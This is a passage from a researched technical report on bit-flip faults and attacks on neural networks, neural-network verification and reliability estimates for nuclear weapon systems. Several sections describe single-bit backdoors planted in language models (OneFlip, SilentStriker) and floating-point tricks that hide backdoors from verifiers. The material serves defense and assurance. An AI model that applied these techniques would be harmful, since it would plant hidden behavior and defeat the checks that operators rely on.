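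A permanent drift does not necessarily make the model worse. Two fault-free training runs that start from different random numbers also end with different weights, and both models may be good. Developers have no correct set of weights to compare with, so they could easily mistake the effects of a subtly harmful fault for ordinary variation.

### Flips that an attacker chooses

The random experiments suggest that severe flips are uncommon, but an attacker does not have to flip bits at random. The row-hammer attack, which also threatens seL4's assumptions, lets one program change bits in another program's memory. In 2019, Hong et al. and Rakin et al. showed that a few well-placed flips could seriously harm image classifiers. Lin et al. later flipped bits in a real GPU's memory, and in *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) found language models that a single flip could disable.

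| Study | Model and format | Flips | Accuracy before and after | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Most of 19 image classifiers, 32-bit | 1 | More than 90% of accuracy lost | Ability to flip a particular bit |
| Rakin and colleagues | ResNet-18, 8-bit | 13 | 69.8% → 0.1% | Full access to the weights |
| Lin and colleagues | ResNet-50, 16-bit | 1 | 80.26% → 0.08% | A program on the same GPU, with error correction off |
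| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, bfloat16 | 1 | 68% → 0% | Full access to the weights |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, bfloat16 | 1 | 77% → 0% | Full access to the weights |

The image classifiers for which the table gives exact figures chose among 1,000 categories, so guessing would score 0.1%. The language models answered four-way multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25%. A score of 0% therefore suggests that they no longer gave answers in the required form, which a user would probably notice. Guo and colleagues tested each attack on only 100 questions and reported the best of three runs, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the overall collapse in accuracy.

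Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million destroyed the accuracy of ResNet-18, while flipping a hundred random ones lowered it by less than a percentage point. In Llama-3.1-8B, Guo and colleagues found 52 bits where a single flip could push accuracy below guessing. A random flip has about a 1 in 2.5 billion chance of hitting one of them. The model certainly has other dangerous bits, because the researchers considered only flips that kept the weight within its layer's normal range, and tested only a short list of those.

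The experiment by Lin and colleagues is stronger evidence of a practical threat, because the attack changed bits in real memory and required no knowledge of the weights. The damage depended heavily on the position of the flipped bit within the number. Of the four flips they tried, the two in a top exponent bit ruined all five image classifiers, and the two in the fraction had almost no effect. The figures in the table are the worst of 50 attempts. They found only eight flips in the parts of the A6000's memory they examined, and none on two other GPUs, an A100 and an RTX 3080.

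Many studies of attacks that flip chosen bits assume more control than attackers have. *ROBBIN* (2026) cites a measurement in which only 0.05% of memory cells were vulnerable to row-hammer, and the vulnerable cells differ from device to device. An attacker may therefore be unable to flip the ideal bit even after finding it. Trying to flip it can also change other bits and visibly ruin the model.

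Some recent attacks aim to do damage without being noticed. *TFL* (2026) describes SilentStriker, which makes a language model give wrong answers in fluent language. Another attack, OneFlip, can plant a backdoor in some 32-bit models by flipping a single bit, according to *BridgeHammer* (2026). The model then behaves normally on most inputs, but when an input contains a particular trigger, it produces an output the attacker chose. Ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

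An attacker may not need the finished model to choose which bits to flip. Developers often build models that interpret images on top of a published language model, and *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that flips chosen on the language model also damage the models built on it.

Until recently, error-correcting code (ECC) was an adequate defense for GPUs against bit-flip attacks. *GPUThor* (2026) notes that the four earlier attacks on GPUs produced only a few dozen flips per bank of memory, too few to defeat ECC. But the paper's full title says that its attack can "exploit ECC-protected GPUs". The calculation for background radiation can't be relied on against such an attack, because it treats two flips in one word as a rare coincidence, and an attacker would be trying to produce them.

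### What checks can detect

The simplest defense is to limit the range of the network's values. Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in one image classifier with a version that never outputs more than 6, and the share of vulnerable weights fell from 47% to 3%. They caution that such changes often require retraining the network. A limit works well against random flips because the severe ones mostly produce huge values. It does not stop the flips that Guo and colleagues chose, which keep every weight within its layer's normal range, as when a sign change turns 0.5 into −0.5.

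Storing weights as integers limits their range too, but rounding them can reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues used 8-bit integers for the most sensitive layers of Phi. On the science questions, accuracy under faults rose from 81.76% to 83.01%, but accuracy without faults fell from 85.20% to 84.39%. By these figures, the change improves average accuracy only if faults occur in more than 39% of runs, far above any realistic upset rate. The change might still be worthwhile if it prevented the rare severe failures, which an average does not show.

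Checksums can detect errors in a network's arithmetic, most of which consists of multiplying tables of numbers. In these multiplications, the results for separate inputs should add up to the result for the sum of those inputs. For example, with weights 5 and 6, the input (1, 2) gives 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and the input (3, 4) gives 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39, for a total of 56. The sum of the inputs, (4, 6), also gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If a single flipped bit changes 39 to 7, the total becomes 24, and the mismatch with 56 reveals the error.

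If the flip instead changes a stored weight from 5 to 13, the results are 25 and 63, which add up to 88. The check calculates 4 × 13 + 6 × 6, which is also 88, so it does not detect the error. This kind of checksum confirms that the processor multiplied correctly by whatever weights were in memory. To detect a changed weight, engineers must compute the checksum of the weights in advance and store it.

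In practice, checksums also need a tolerance because floating-point arithmetic rounds its results, so errors smaller than the tolerance go undetected. Huang and colleagues recovered 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults by checking only the layers that do not expand their inputs, which account for about a third of this arithmetic.

They also tried calculating the first token of each answer twice and starting again if the results differed. This caught 82% of the harmful arithmetic faults and delayed the first token by about 3%. Like the checksum, however, repetition can miss flipped weights. If both calculations use the same flipped weight, they will produce the same wrong token, just as three voting channels agree when they share a wrong specification. Using a second copy of the weights on a separate GPU would avoid this, but would double the hardware.

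Stored weights allow a better check because they do not change while the model runs, so any difference from the original file is an error. A program can regularly compute a cyclic redundancy check, like the one that NORAD added to its messages, and compare it with the value for the file. This catches any single flip, whether random or chosen, including one that leaves the weight in its normal range or plants a backdoor. An attacker might find several flips that together leave the cyclic redundancy check unchanged, but a cryptographic hash makes such a search impractical. The model may still give wrong answers between checks, so a system that takes irreversible actions would have to run the check before each of them.

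Comparing the weights with the saved file can't detect errors that were already there when the file was saved. If silent corruption during training altered the weights before then, the file contains the damaged values, and every later check against it will pass.

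## What can be specified and proved about a neural network

A network may do its job badly even if its weights never change. To check whether it does the job well, engineers need a precise statement of what the job is. They can write one for a lock, but not for most of the tasks people give to neural networks. A proof about a network therefore usually establishes something much narrower than that its answers are right.

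### Learned systems in nuclear command

Public proposals to use AI mostly concern the warning and command systems around nuclear weapons rather than the small controllers inside them. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical commentary in The New Republic, claims that the US military is also building AI into systems that predict launches.

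Accounts differ on how far AI has been integrated into nuclear systems. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, integration is under way, but work on safety frameworks for it is not. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some nuclear work continues, such as on the cybersecurity of command systems. Both accounts may be right, since a low-priority project can still be under way.

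In November 2024, China publicly agreed that humans must maintain control of nuclear weapons, a commitment the United States had already made. In 2026, Scharre and Depp were still citing China's agreement as "modest progress" and a valuable first step. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US officials, likewise treats it as only a starting point.

The agreement is about who decides to use a weapon. A network that sorts sensor data before an officer sees it would not violate the agreement, but it could still influence the decision. In June 1980, officers recognized the false alarms partly because no satellite or radar had detected a missile. If a network had been interpreting the sensor data, that independent evidence would have depended on the network being right.

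### Why a launch detector has no complete specification

The lock in the earlier example opens for only one sequence of 20 pulses, so one sentence can specify the correct response to every possible input.

Now consider a detector that receives an infrared image of 100 by 100 pixels. The requirement is just as short:

AG (alarm ↔ launch)

The double arrow means that each side is true exactly when the other is. But *launch* is an event in the world, and the detector receives only pixels. A few facts about a barrier and a damper were enough to connect the zoo turnstile computer's signals to people entering. To connect pixels to launches, engineers would need to describe what every kind of launch looks like in every kind of weather, and what everything else looks like. If they could describe all this in terms of pixels, programmers could write an ordinary program from the description and would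 not need a network.

Some images have no right answer because a launch and something harmless can produce the same sensor reading, and no rule about that reading can tell them apart. The New Republic describes a Cold War incident in which someone mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet nuclear attack.

### Examples in place of a specification

Developers train and test networks on a finite set of examples and expect them to generalize to new inputs (*DeepSafe*, 2017). The training data, training objective and test set together fill much of the role of a specification, and each can be wrong.

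The training data contain the right answers for particular cases. If every launch in the data took place under a clear sky, the data don't specify what the network should do when there are clouds. This gap is equivalent to a missing requirement in a written specification. The proportions in the data matter too. Suppose half the training images show launches, and a certain kind of blurry image is equally common among launches and non-launches. The network will learn that such an image means a launch half the time. But if only one in a billion images in actual use shows a launch, the correct figure is about one in a billion.

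The training objective is the number that the training program tries to reduce, usually an average penalty for errors. Suppose a false alarm costs F, a missed launch costs M, and the probability that a given image shows a launch is p. Sounding the alarm has an expected penalty of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected penalty of pM. The alarm is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If missed launches and false alarms carry equal penalties, the network should sound the alarm only when a launch is more likely than not. If the penalty for a missed launch is 99 times larger, it should sound the alarm once the probability of a launch reaches 1%. The ratio of the penalties therefore sets the tradeoff between "always" and "never", and a developer who accepts a default objective chooses that tradeoff without discussing it with anyone.

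The test set is supposed to reveal mistakes in the other two. At one image per second, a detector processes about 32 million images a year. If it raised no false alarms on a million harmless test images, the rule of 3/n would support a false-alarm rate below three in a million, which still allows about 95 false alarms a year. This bound holds only if the test images resemble real ones. Attacks are rare, so many of the test images would probably have to come from a simulator. If the training images came from the same simulator, the network could pass the test by relying on the simulator's quirks.

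### Bounding a small network by hand

Mathematical proof can still establish facts about a trained network, because the network is a definite calculation. Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons:

a = ReLU(x + y)

b = ReLU(x − y)

The network's score is a − b. The network outputs "A" if the score is positive and "B" otherwise. For x = 2 and y = 1, a is 3, b is 1 and the score is 2, so the output is "A".

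Suppose engineers want to know whether the answer stays A when each input changes by up to 0.4. They can't test every such input, but they can calculate with ranges:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| y | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| a | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| b | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| score | 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4 | 3.8 − 0.2 = 3.6 |

The lower bound on the score is above zero, so the network outputs A throughout the region. This is a proof by abstraction, like one that lets a sensor send arbitrary signals. The bound is below the true minimum of 1.2 because it combines the smallest a with the largest b, which no single input produces together.

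If the inputs can change by up to 0.6, this pessimism makes the proof fail. The lowest a is 1.8 and the highest b is 2.2, so the lower bound on the score is −0.4, even though the network still answers A everywhere. Splitting the region in two fixes this. If x is between 1.4 and 2, a is at least 1.8 and b is at most 1.6. If x is between 2 and 2.6, a is at least 2.4 and b is at most 2.2. The score is at least 0.2 in both halves, which completes the proof.

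The best current tools work similarly but also track how each bound depends on the inputs, so they need fewer splits. They may still need a great many, because each ReLU neuron's sum may be positive or negative, and a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs.

### Stable answers and correct answers

The hand calculation proved local robustness, the property that researchers most often try to prove about networks. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines it as requiring that every input in a small neighborhood of a chosen input x\* get the same class as x\*. For images, the neighborhood usually contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount ε.

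Robustness requires a network's output to stay the same across similar inputs, whether or not that output is correct. If a detector classifies a radar image of geese as missiles, a robustness proof around that image shows that the detector will make the same mistake on every similar image. A network that always outputs "no launch" is robust around every image, just as the toy controller whose output never turned on satisfied its "never" property.

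Researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which its answer provably stays the same under any change within a set limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for networks trained to be easy to verify. One network classifies 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly, and its certified accuracy is 66.0% when each pixel may change by up to 2/255 of its range. On a harder set with 200 categories, another network classifies 41.2% of images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 27.8%. Certified accuracy applies only to the particular images tested, because a person had to label them.

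The neighborhoods are also very small. An object that moves slightly across an image can change many pixels by large amounts, which puts the new image outside the region the proof covers. Some researchers define the region by physical movement instead. One benchmark (a set of test problems) in the competition tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter.

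The region is even harder to choose for language. Another benchmark, safeNLP, concerns small networks that could screen messages to a chatbot, for example by recognizing when a user asks whether it is human. Its designers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers. The property to prove is that the network classifies every point in the smallest box around those lists the same way as the original sentence. Of 1,080 such properties, the best tools proved 418 and found counterexamples to the other 662. Some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. A proof covers a new rewording only if the rewording's numbers fall inside the box, and it does not cover the language model that produces those numbers.

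### What engineers proved about ACAS Xu

People can describe the jobs of some networks more precisely, such as those in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) explains that ACAS Xu's 45 networks approximate a large lookup table to save memory and time. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible instructions.

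*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verification tool and applied it to these networks. According to *Vehicle* (2022), it was one of the first tools to prove properties specific to a network's job as well as robustness. Engineers wrote ten such properties. One is that "clear of conflict" must never be the lowest-ranked instruction if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Such a property covers a whole range of situations and specifies a wrong answer, unlike local robustness.

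Checking four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each makes 186 queries. The early checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per query, and three tools settled all 186. They proved the property in 139 queries and found a counterexample in the other 47.

A counterexample shows that the network violates the property, and someone who understands aircraft then has to decide which of the two is wrong. The engineers had expected some of the properties to apply only to certain networks, so a violation by another network may be harmless. A network could also satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice, because the properties do not restrict its advice in most situations. Engineers can at least compare the network's advice with the old table, whereas a launch detector has no such table. Both systems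 take sensor readings as inputs, so the proofs also depend on accurate readings.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Ladner and colleagues' results show that the number of parameters (weights and similar learned numbers) is only part of what makes a neural network hard to verify. The table gives the best tool's result on six benchmarks.

| Task | Parameters per network | Inputs that vary | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
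|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Screening sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Recognizing malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Generating images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Classifying photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Recognizing traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

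The image-generating networks include the largest in the table, but the tools settled nearly every query about them because only five inputs vary. No tool proved anything about the traffic sign networks. These proportions don't represent networks in general, because organizers and participants choose the benchmarks. The TinyImageNet benchmark, for example, leaves out images that a simple method can handle.

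The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the number in an 8-billion-parameter language model. The competition's vision transformers are a fairer comparison, because most language models are also transformers. These vision transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their designers simplified them to make verification possible. The language models in the fault experiments described earlier have about 30 layers and billions of parameters. Nobody has proved anything comparable about networks of that size, and even if verification tools could handle them, it would be hard to specify what to prove.

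The tools can also be wrong. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect. Many of these answers were reported violations without a valid counterexample. Such errors waste time, but a false proof is more dangerous because it creates false confidence. The organizers want each tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check, much as Coq checks proofs about ordinary software.

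### Arithmetic that depends on the order

Most verification tools analyse a network as a function on real numbers, but computers usually run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. The toy weapon controller does not have this problem, because a working chip represents true and false exactly.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate proofs about neural networks. They took a trained network that a verification tool had classified as robust and searched for inputs that contradicted this result when the network ran. They also constructed a network that made another tool give wrong results. Szász and colleagues describe a related 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploits rounding inside the verification tool's solver.

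Careful programming can fix a tool's own rounding errors. Szász and colleagues point to a deeper problem, which remains even if the tool calculates perfectly. The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions, and hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next. Consider

t = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

In real arithmetic, t is 1. In 32-bit floating point, 2²⁴ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds back to 2²⁴, so a computer that works from left to right gets 0. If it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1.

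An attacker could use this to hide a backdoor. Suppose the score of the small network above were a − b − 100(1 − t). In real arithmetic t is 1, so the last term is zero and the proof that the answer is A still holds. A machine that calculates t as 0 subtracts 100 from the score and gives the answer B for every input in the region. Szász and colleagues built similar networks whose hidden behavior depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic operations, and none of the verification tools they tested detected it.

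Their attack requires someone to plant unusual weights, so it is mainly a reason to know where a network came from. Rounding errors in an honestly trained network are usually tiny, and engineers can guard against many of them by requiring a score well above zero, though they still need a reliable bound on the error. The competition had a milder version of this problem because its earlier rules allowed small numerical violations. In principle, one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could receive credit. In 2026 the organizers began requiring counterexample inputs to satisfy the specification exactly, but they acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on details of the arithmetic.

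One way to avoid this problem is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each value as a whole number of small, equal steps. Szász and colleagues note that its rounding errors have known limits. Adding whole numbers also gives the same result in any order, provided the total fits in the available bits. A small device could reasonably use fixed-point arithmetic.

### Proofs that include changed weights

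All these proofs assume fixed weights, so if a particle flips a bit in a weight, the proof does not apply to the resulting network. Some researchers now let the weights vary as well as the inputs. Ladner and colleagues mention that the latest version of NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can analyse changes to the weights.

How much this helps with hardware faults depends on how large a change in each weight the proof covers. If it covers changes of up to 1%, it covers a flip in any of the last four bits of a 16-bit floating-point weight. Those flips are mostly harmless, and the proof does not cover the far more damaging flip of the top exponent bit.

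*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool for analysing networks that store their weights as small integers, so even the worst flip keeps a weight within a known range. The tool checks whether the network still gives the intended class for every input in a region and every allowed choice of flips.

The small network above can show how this works. Store its weights as 4-bit integers from −8 to 7, with each step worth 1/7, so that a weight of 1 is stored as 7 and a weight of −1 as −7. In the score a − b, the weight of b is −1, with the bits 1001. Flipping one bit gives 1, −3, −5 or −8. A tool can cover all four possibilities, and the original, by letting the weight range from −8/7 to 1/7. For inputs within 0.4 of the original, the score is then at least

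2.2 − (8/7) × 1.8 ≈ 0.14

The answer remains A, so no single flip in this weight can change it. But the weight of a has bits 0111, and flipping the first turns 7 into −1. At x = 2 and y = 1, the score becomes −3/7 − 1, or about −1.4, and the answer changes to B. Engineers would now know that the weight of a needs protection.

BFAVerifier first makes this kind of calculation for each weight, dividing the range into smaller ones where necessary. It passes any weights it can't verify this way to a slower, exact solver. Checking each damaged network separately would take much longer, because a network of about the size used for ACAS Xu, with 13,000 8-bit parameters, has 104,000 possible single-bit flips and about 5.4 billion possible pairs of flips.

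Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and weights of 4 to 8 bits, some trained to read handwritten digits and others for ACAS Xu. They allowed one to four bit flips, by default all in a single parameter. The range calculation was up to 30 times as fast as checking damaged networks one by one and proved a similar number of tasks. They report that BFAVerifier could show, for most of the ordinary networks in their benchmark, that no successful attack existed.

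This is probably the closest that network verification has come to the fault-aware proofs for controllers, and it has similar limits. The proofs allow bit flips in only one parameter, much as proofs about circuits allow only one fault. That restriction suits background radiation but not a nuclear burst, or an attacker who can flip bits in several weights. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the network converts its stored integers back and calculates in floating point, so the rounding problem remains. Each proof still covers only one region of inputs and shows only that flips don't change the answer there.

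### Faster tools and narrower tasks

Neural network verification is improving quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered that year. Eleven entered in 2026. Two researchers had an AI programming assistant, Claude Code, write the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. It settled 3,108 queries in the main part of the competition, compared with the winner's 3,164, and gave no incorrect answers. If two people can produce a good verification tool this quickly with AI, engineers may soon be able to check a network with several independently written tools.

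The specification language is also expanding, and the version that the competition adopted in 2026 can express properties that compare two networks or two runs of the same network. One such property is monotonicity, which requires that a larger input never produce a smaller output. For instance, engineers could require that a stronger heat signal never lower a launch detector's score if everything else stays the same. This would rule out one kind of absurd behavior without requiring them to define what a launch looks like.

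The best results come from tasks with few inputs and a clear physical goal. In one competition benchmark, tools check whether networks used in control problems with two to six variables satisfy their safety conditions in every state within fixed limits, not only near chosen examples. Three tools settled all 12 queries, proving six and refuting six. In another benchmark, tools check whether a network that steers a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, keeps it stable. The two best tools proved 68 of 80 queries and refuted the rest.

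Stability is a requirement on the aircraft's behavior, so these 68 proofs establish more than local robustness does. But the quadrotor in the proofs is a small neural network trained to imitate the equations of flight. The results apply to a real aircraft only if that imitation is accurate enough. Engineers can at least test this environment assumption by flying a real quadrotor.

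## Estimating the remaining risk, alone and in combined systems

Flying a real quadrotor can expose a bad assumption, but no practical number of flights would show that failures are as rare as weapon safety goals require. To judge whether a system meets such a goal, engineers have to combine the evidence from tests and proofs, then estimate the remaining doubt.

### How many failure-free trials it takes

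Suppose a device fails on each trial with probability p, independently of all other trials. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the chance of at least one failure in n trials as

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a program has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each independent trial, about 3 million trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. This is the basis of the 3/n rule: after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. If engineers see a failure and fix its cause, they have a different program and should restart the count.

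Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, name the arming of nuclear warheads among the uses of software where this matters. They consider a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A single copy that just met this limit would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

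Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military command system. By the program's 40th failure, testers had run it for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, they had run it for 74,364 units, and the estimate had risen to 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first.

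These results are less discouraging for a small gate than for a flight computer, because a gate may make its critical decision only rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and testers can try ten a second, the expected test time for the same goal falls to 16 days. At that rate, 3 million trials would take three and a half days. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

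### Why the trials must resemble real use

Running many trials gives little assurance if the trials differ from real use. In the toy controller that did not clear Monday's code, the fault appears only when one session follows another. Testers who reset the device before every trial could run 3 million or 3 billion trials without seeing the fault.

Representative trials are harder to arrange for a neural network that interprets images. Nobody knows how often each kind of cloud, glare or sensor noise will occur, and an enemy may create a scene that is missing from the test set. Successive images are also far from independent. A detector that takes one image a second collects 3 million in 35 days, but most are almost the same as the one before, and together they cover only about a month of weather. Retraining the network changes its weights, so the count of trials starts again. Engineers who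 change a controller must also repeat their tests, but they can rerun the proof too.

For accidents, engineers would need a random sample of the fires and crashes that weapons might experience in the future, and no such sample exists.

### What a proof adds to the estimate

A test estimates how often a device fails, while a proof gives a reason to believe that its logic never fails. The probability that this belief is wrong is different from a failure rate. If a device has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on each use, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses is 63%. If instead there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its design contains any fault, the chance that a design fault ever causes a failure is at most one in 1,000, however often people use the device.

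Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a component "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure. A valid proof does not guarantee perfection, because the specification may be wrong. To judge how likely a component is to be imperfect, assessors would consider how well the formal specification captures the critical properties, how much of the system the proof covers, and whether tests have revealed any failures. Littlewood and Rushby regard probabilities of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 as credible.

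In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said they had not yet done so for any. Simple weapon controllers are among the better candidates for such assurance today. Littlewood and Strigini also noted that finding a mistake in a proof does not show how often the program will fail.

### One reliable channel and one possibly perfect channel

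Littlewood and Rushby's model grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. A dangerous failure requires both systems to fail on the same demand.

Engineers can't multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary systems to find how often both will fail, because some demands are difficult for both. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each system independently fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000, and both fail together on one in 10,000. Multiplying would give one in a million, which is a hundred times too low. Experiments summarized in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous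 Road vehicleS* (2020) found that using two different programs reduces the failure probability by a factor of ten to a hundred on average, which is a large benefit but much smaller than if failures were independent.

The calculation is simpler if the second channel may be perfect. Call the main channel A and the simple one B. The pair can fail only if A fails on the current demand and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. But B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, whichever demand arrives. If assessors already know both probabilities, learning that B is imperfect tells them nothing more about whether A will fail this time. Therefore

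P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

If each probability on the right is one in 1,000, the bound is one in a million.

### Adding a doubtful specification and a shared part

Both channels may come from the same mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for faults that the channels have in common, and assume that such a fault makes both fail on every demand. Writing P_A and P_B for the two probabilities above, the bound becomes

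C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Suppose there is a one-in-100 chance that the shared specification is wrong and a one-in-100,000 chance that a shared hardware fault disables both channels on a given demand. These probabilities are small enough to add.

| Cause of failure | Probability per demand | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification for both channels | 10,000 in a million | 99.89% |
| Shared hardware fault | 10 in a million | 0.10% |
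| A fails and B is imperfect | 1 in a million | 0.01% |
| Total | 10,011 in a million | 100% |

The specification contributes 10,000 times as much to the total as the two channels' separate weaknesses. Making B's proof ten times more trustworthy would lower the total only from 10,011 to 10,010.1 in a million. Halving the doubt about the specification would almost halve the total.

The specification term is deliberately pessimistic. If a mistake in the specification affected only one demand in 1,000, the term would be 10 in a million and the total 21 in a million. The total would also be 21 in a million if the channels came from different specifications and the doubt applied only to B's. B's probability of imperfection would rise to 11 in 1,000, but A would still have to fail at the same time. Writing a separate specification for the second channel can therefore reduce the estimated risk a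 great deal, even if that specification is no better than the first.

Littlewood and Rushby's own example uses a much smaller C of one in 100,000, with one in 1,000 for A and one in 100 for B, which gives about two in 100,000. They justify the small C by noting that the channels share only the critical safety requirements, which engineers examine more closely than ordinary details. A C of one in 100 may well be too pessimistic for a short requirement that several teams have reviewed. But the translation errors found in practice make one in 100,000 hard to defend for a formula that one analyst wrote by hand.

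British assessors often refuse to accept a claimed failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for a whole system, because they expect that some doubt about basic requirements will always remain. With a limit like that, even two excellent channels could not support a claim of one in a million.

### Where the probability of imperfection comes from

A device is either perfect or not, so to give it a probability of imperfection, Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that the same developers might have written for the same problem using the same methods. The probability is the proportion of those programs that contain a fault. Nobody can count them, and the researchers admit that they "really have little idea" what values assessors would choose in practice.

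A record of past success can't justify a very small probability of failure either. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed n times in a row. That person should expect the next product to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, the chance of a failure next time is one in 10. To reach one in 1,000 this way, the method would need 998 successes and no failures. There are nowhere near that many formally verified weapon controllers, and the record of verified software is not spotless. The developers of HACL* twice found bugs in its specifications after finishing the proofs.

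Testing can help here, because a perfect device never fails a correct test. Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a gate is imperfect, and that an imperfect gate would fail once in 1,000 uses. After 5,000 representative trials without a failure, the chance that it is imperfect falls to about one in 1,300. If an imperfect gate would fail only once in a billion uses, the same trials would leave the 10% almost unchanged, but the gate would be much less dangerous. The main concern is a fault that never appears in the tests but appears often in an accident or an attack.

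Littlewood and Rushby also argue that experience with aircraft software supports low probabilities of imperfection when developers follow the strictest guidelines. This experience is reasonable evidence for ordinary flight but weaker evidence for a weapon controller, whose most important situation may first arise in an accident.

### When one doubt makes another more likely

The probabilities in these formulas are partly judgments, and judgments about two channels can be related. If testers see channel A fail, they may wonder whether its developers understood the requirements, and so trust channel B less too.

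An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the developers are excellent, in which case A never fails and B is perfect. There is a 10% chance that they are careless, in which case A fails on one demand in 100 and B has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect. The average for each channel is one in 1,000, and multiplying the averages gives one in a million. But the correct average of the product is

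0.9 × 0 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000

which is ten times larger.

Littlewood and Rushby reply that difficult demands shouldn't create this kind of link, because A's failures happen on particular demands, whereas B's perfection concerns all demands. They argue that any remaining link must come from something the channels share, such as a misunderstood requirement, so assessors can include it in C. In the example, a C of one in 100,000 would be just large enough to cover the difference. But assessors can allow only for a link they suspect. Littlewood and Rushby also concede that C then mixes real shared faults with uncertainty about the assessors' judgment.

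Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, treat the assessors' uncertainty differently. In one result, the assessor states a limit for each channel and a confidence in each limit. If someone is 95% sure that A fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% sure that B's chance of imperfection is below one in 10,000, that person can be at least 85% sure that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. This holds even if the two judgments are related, because the chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed 5% plus 10%. But the result doesn't limit the pair's failure probability if either judgment is wrong. If the pair could be certain to fail in that case, the average risk might be as high as 15%.

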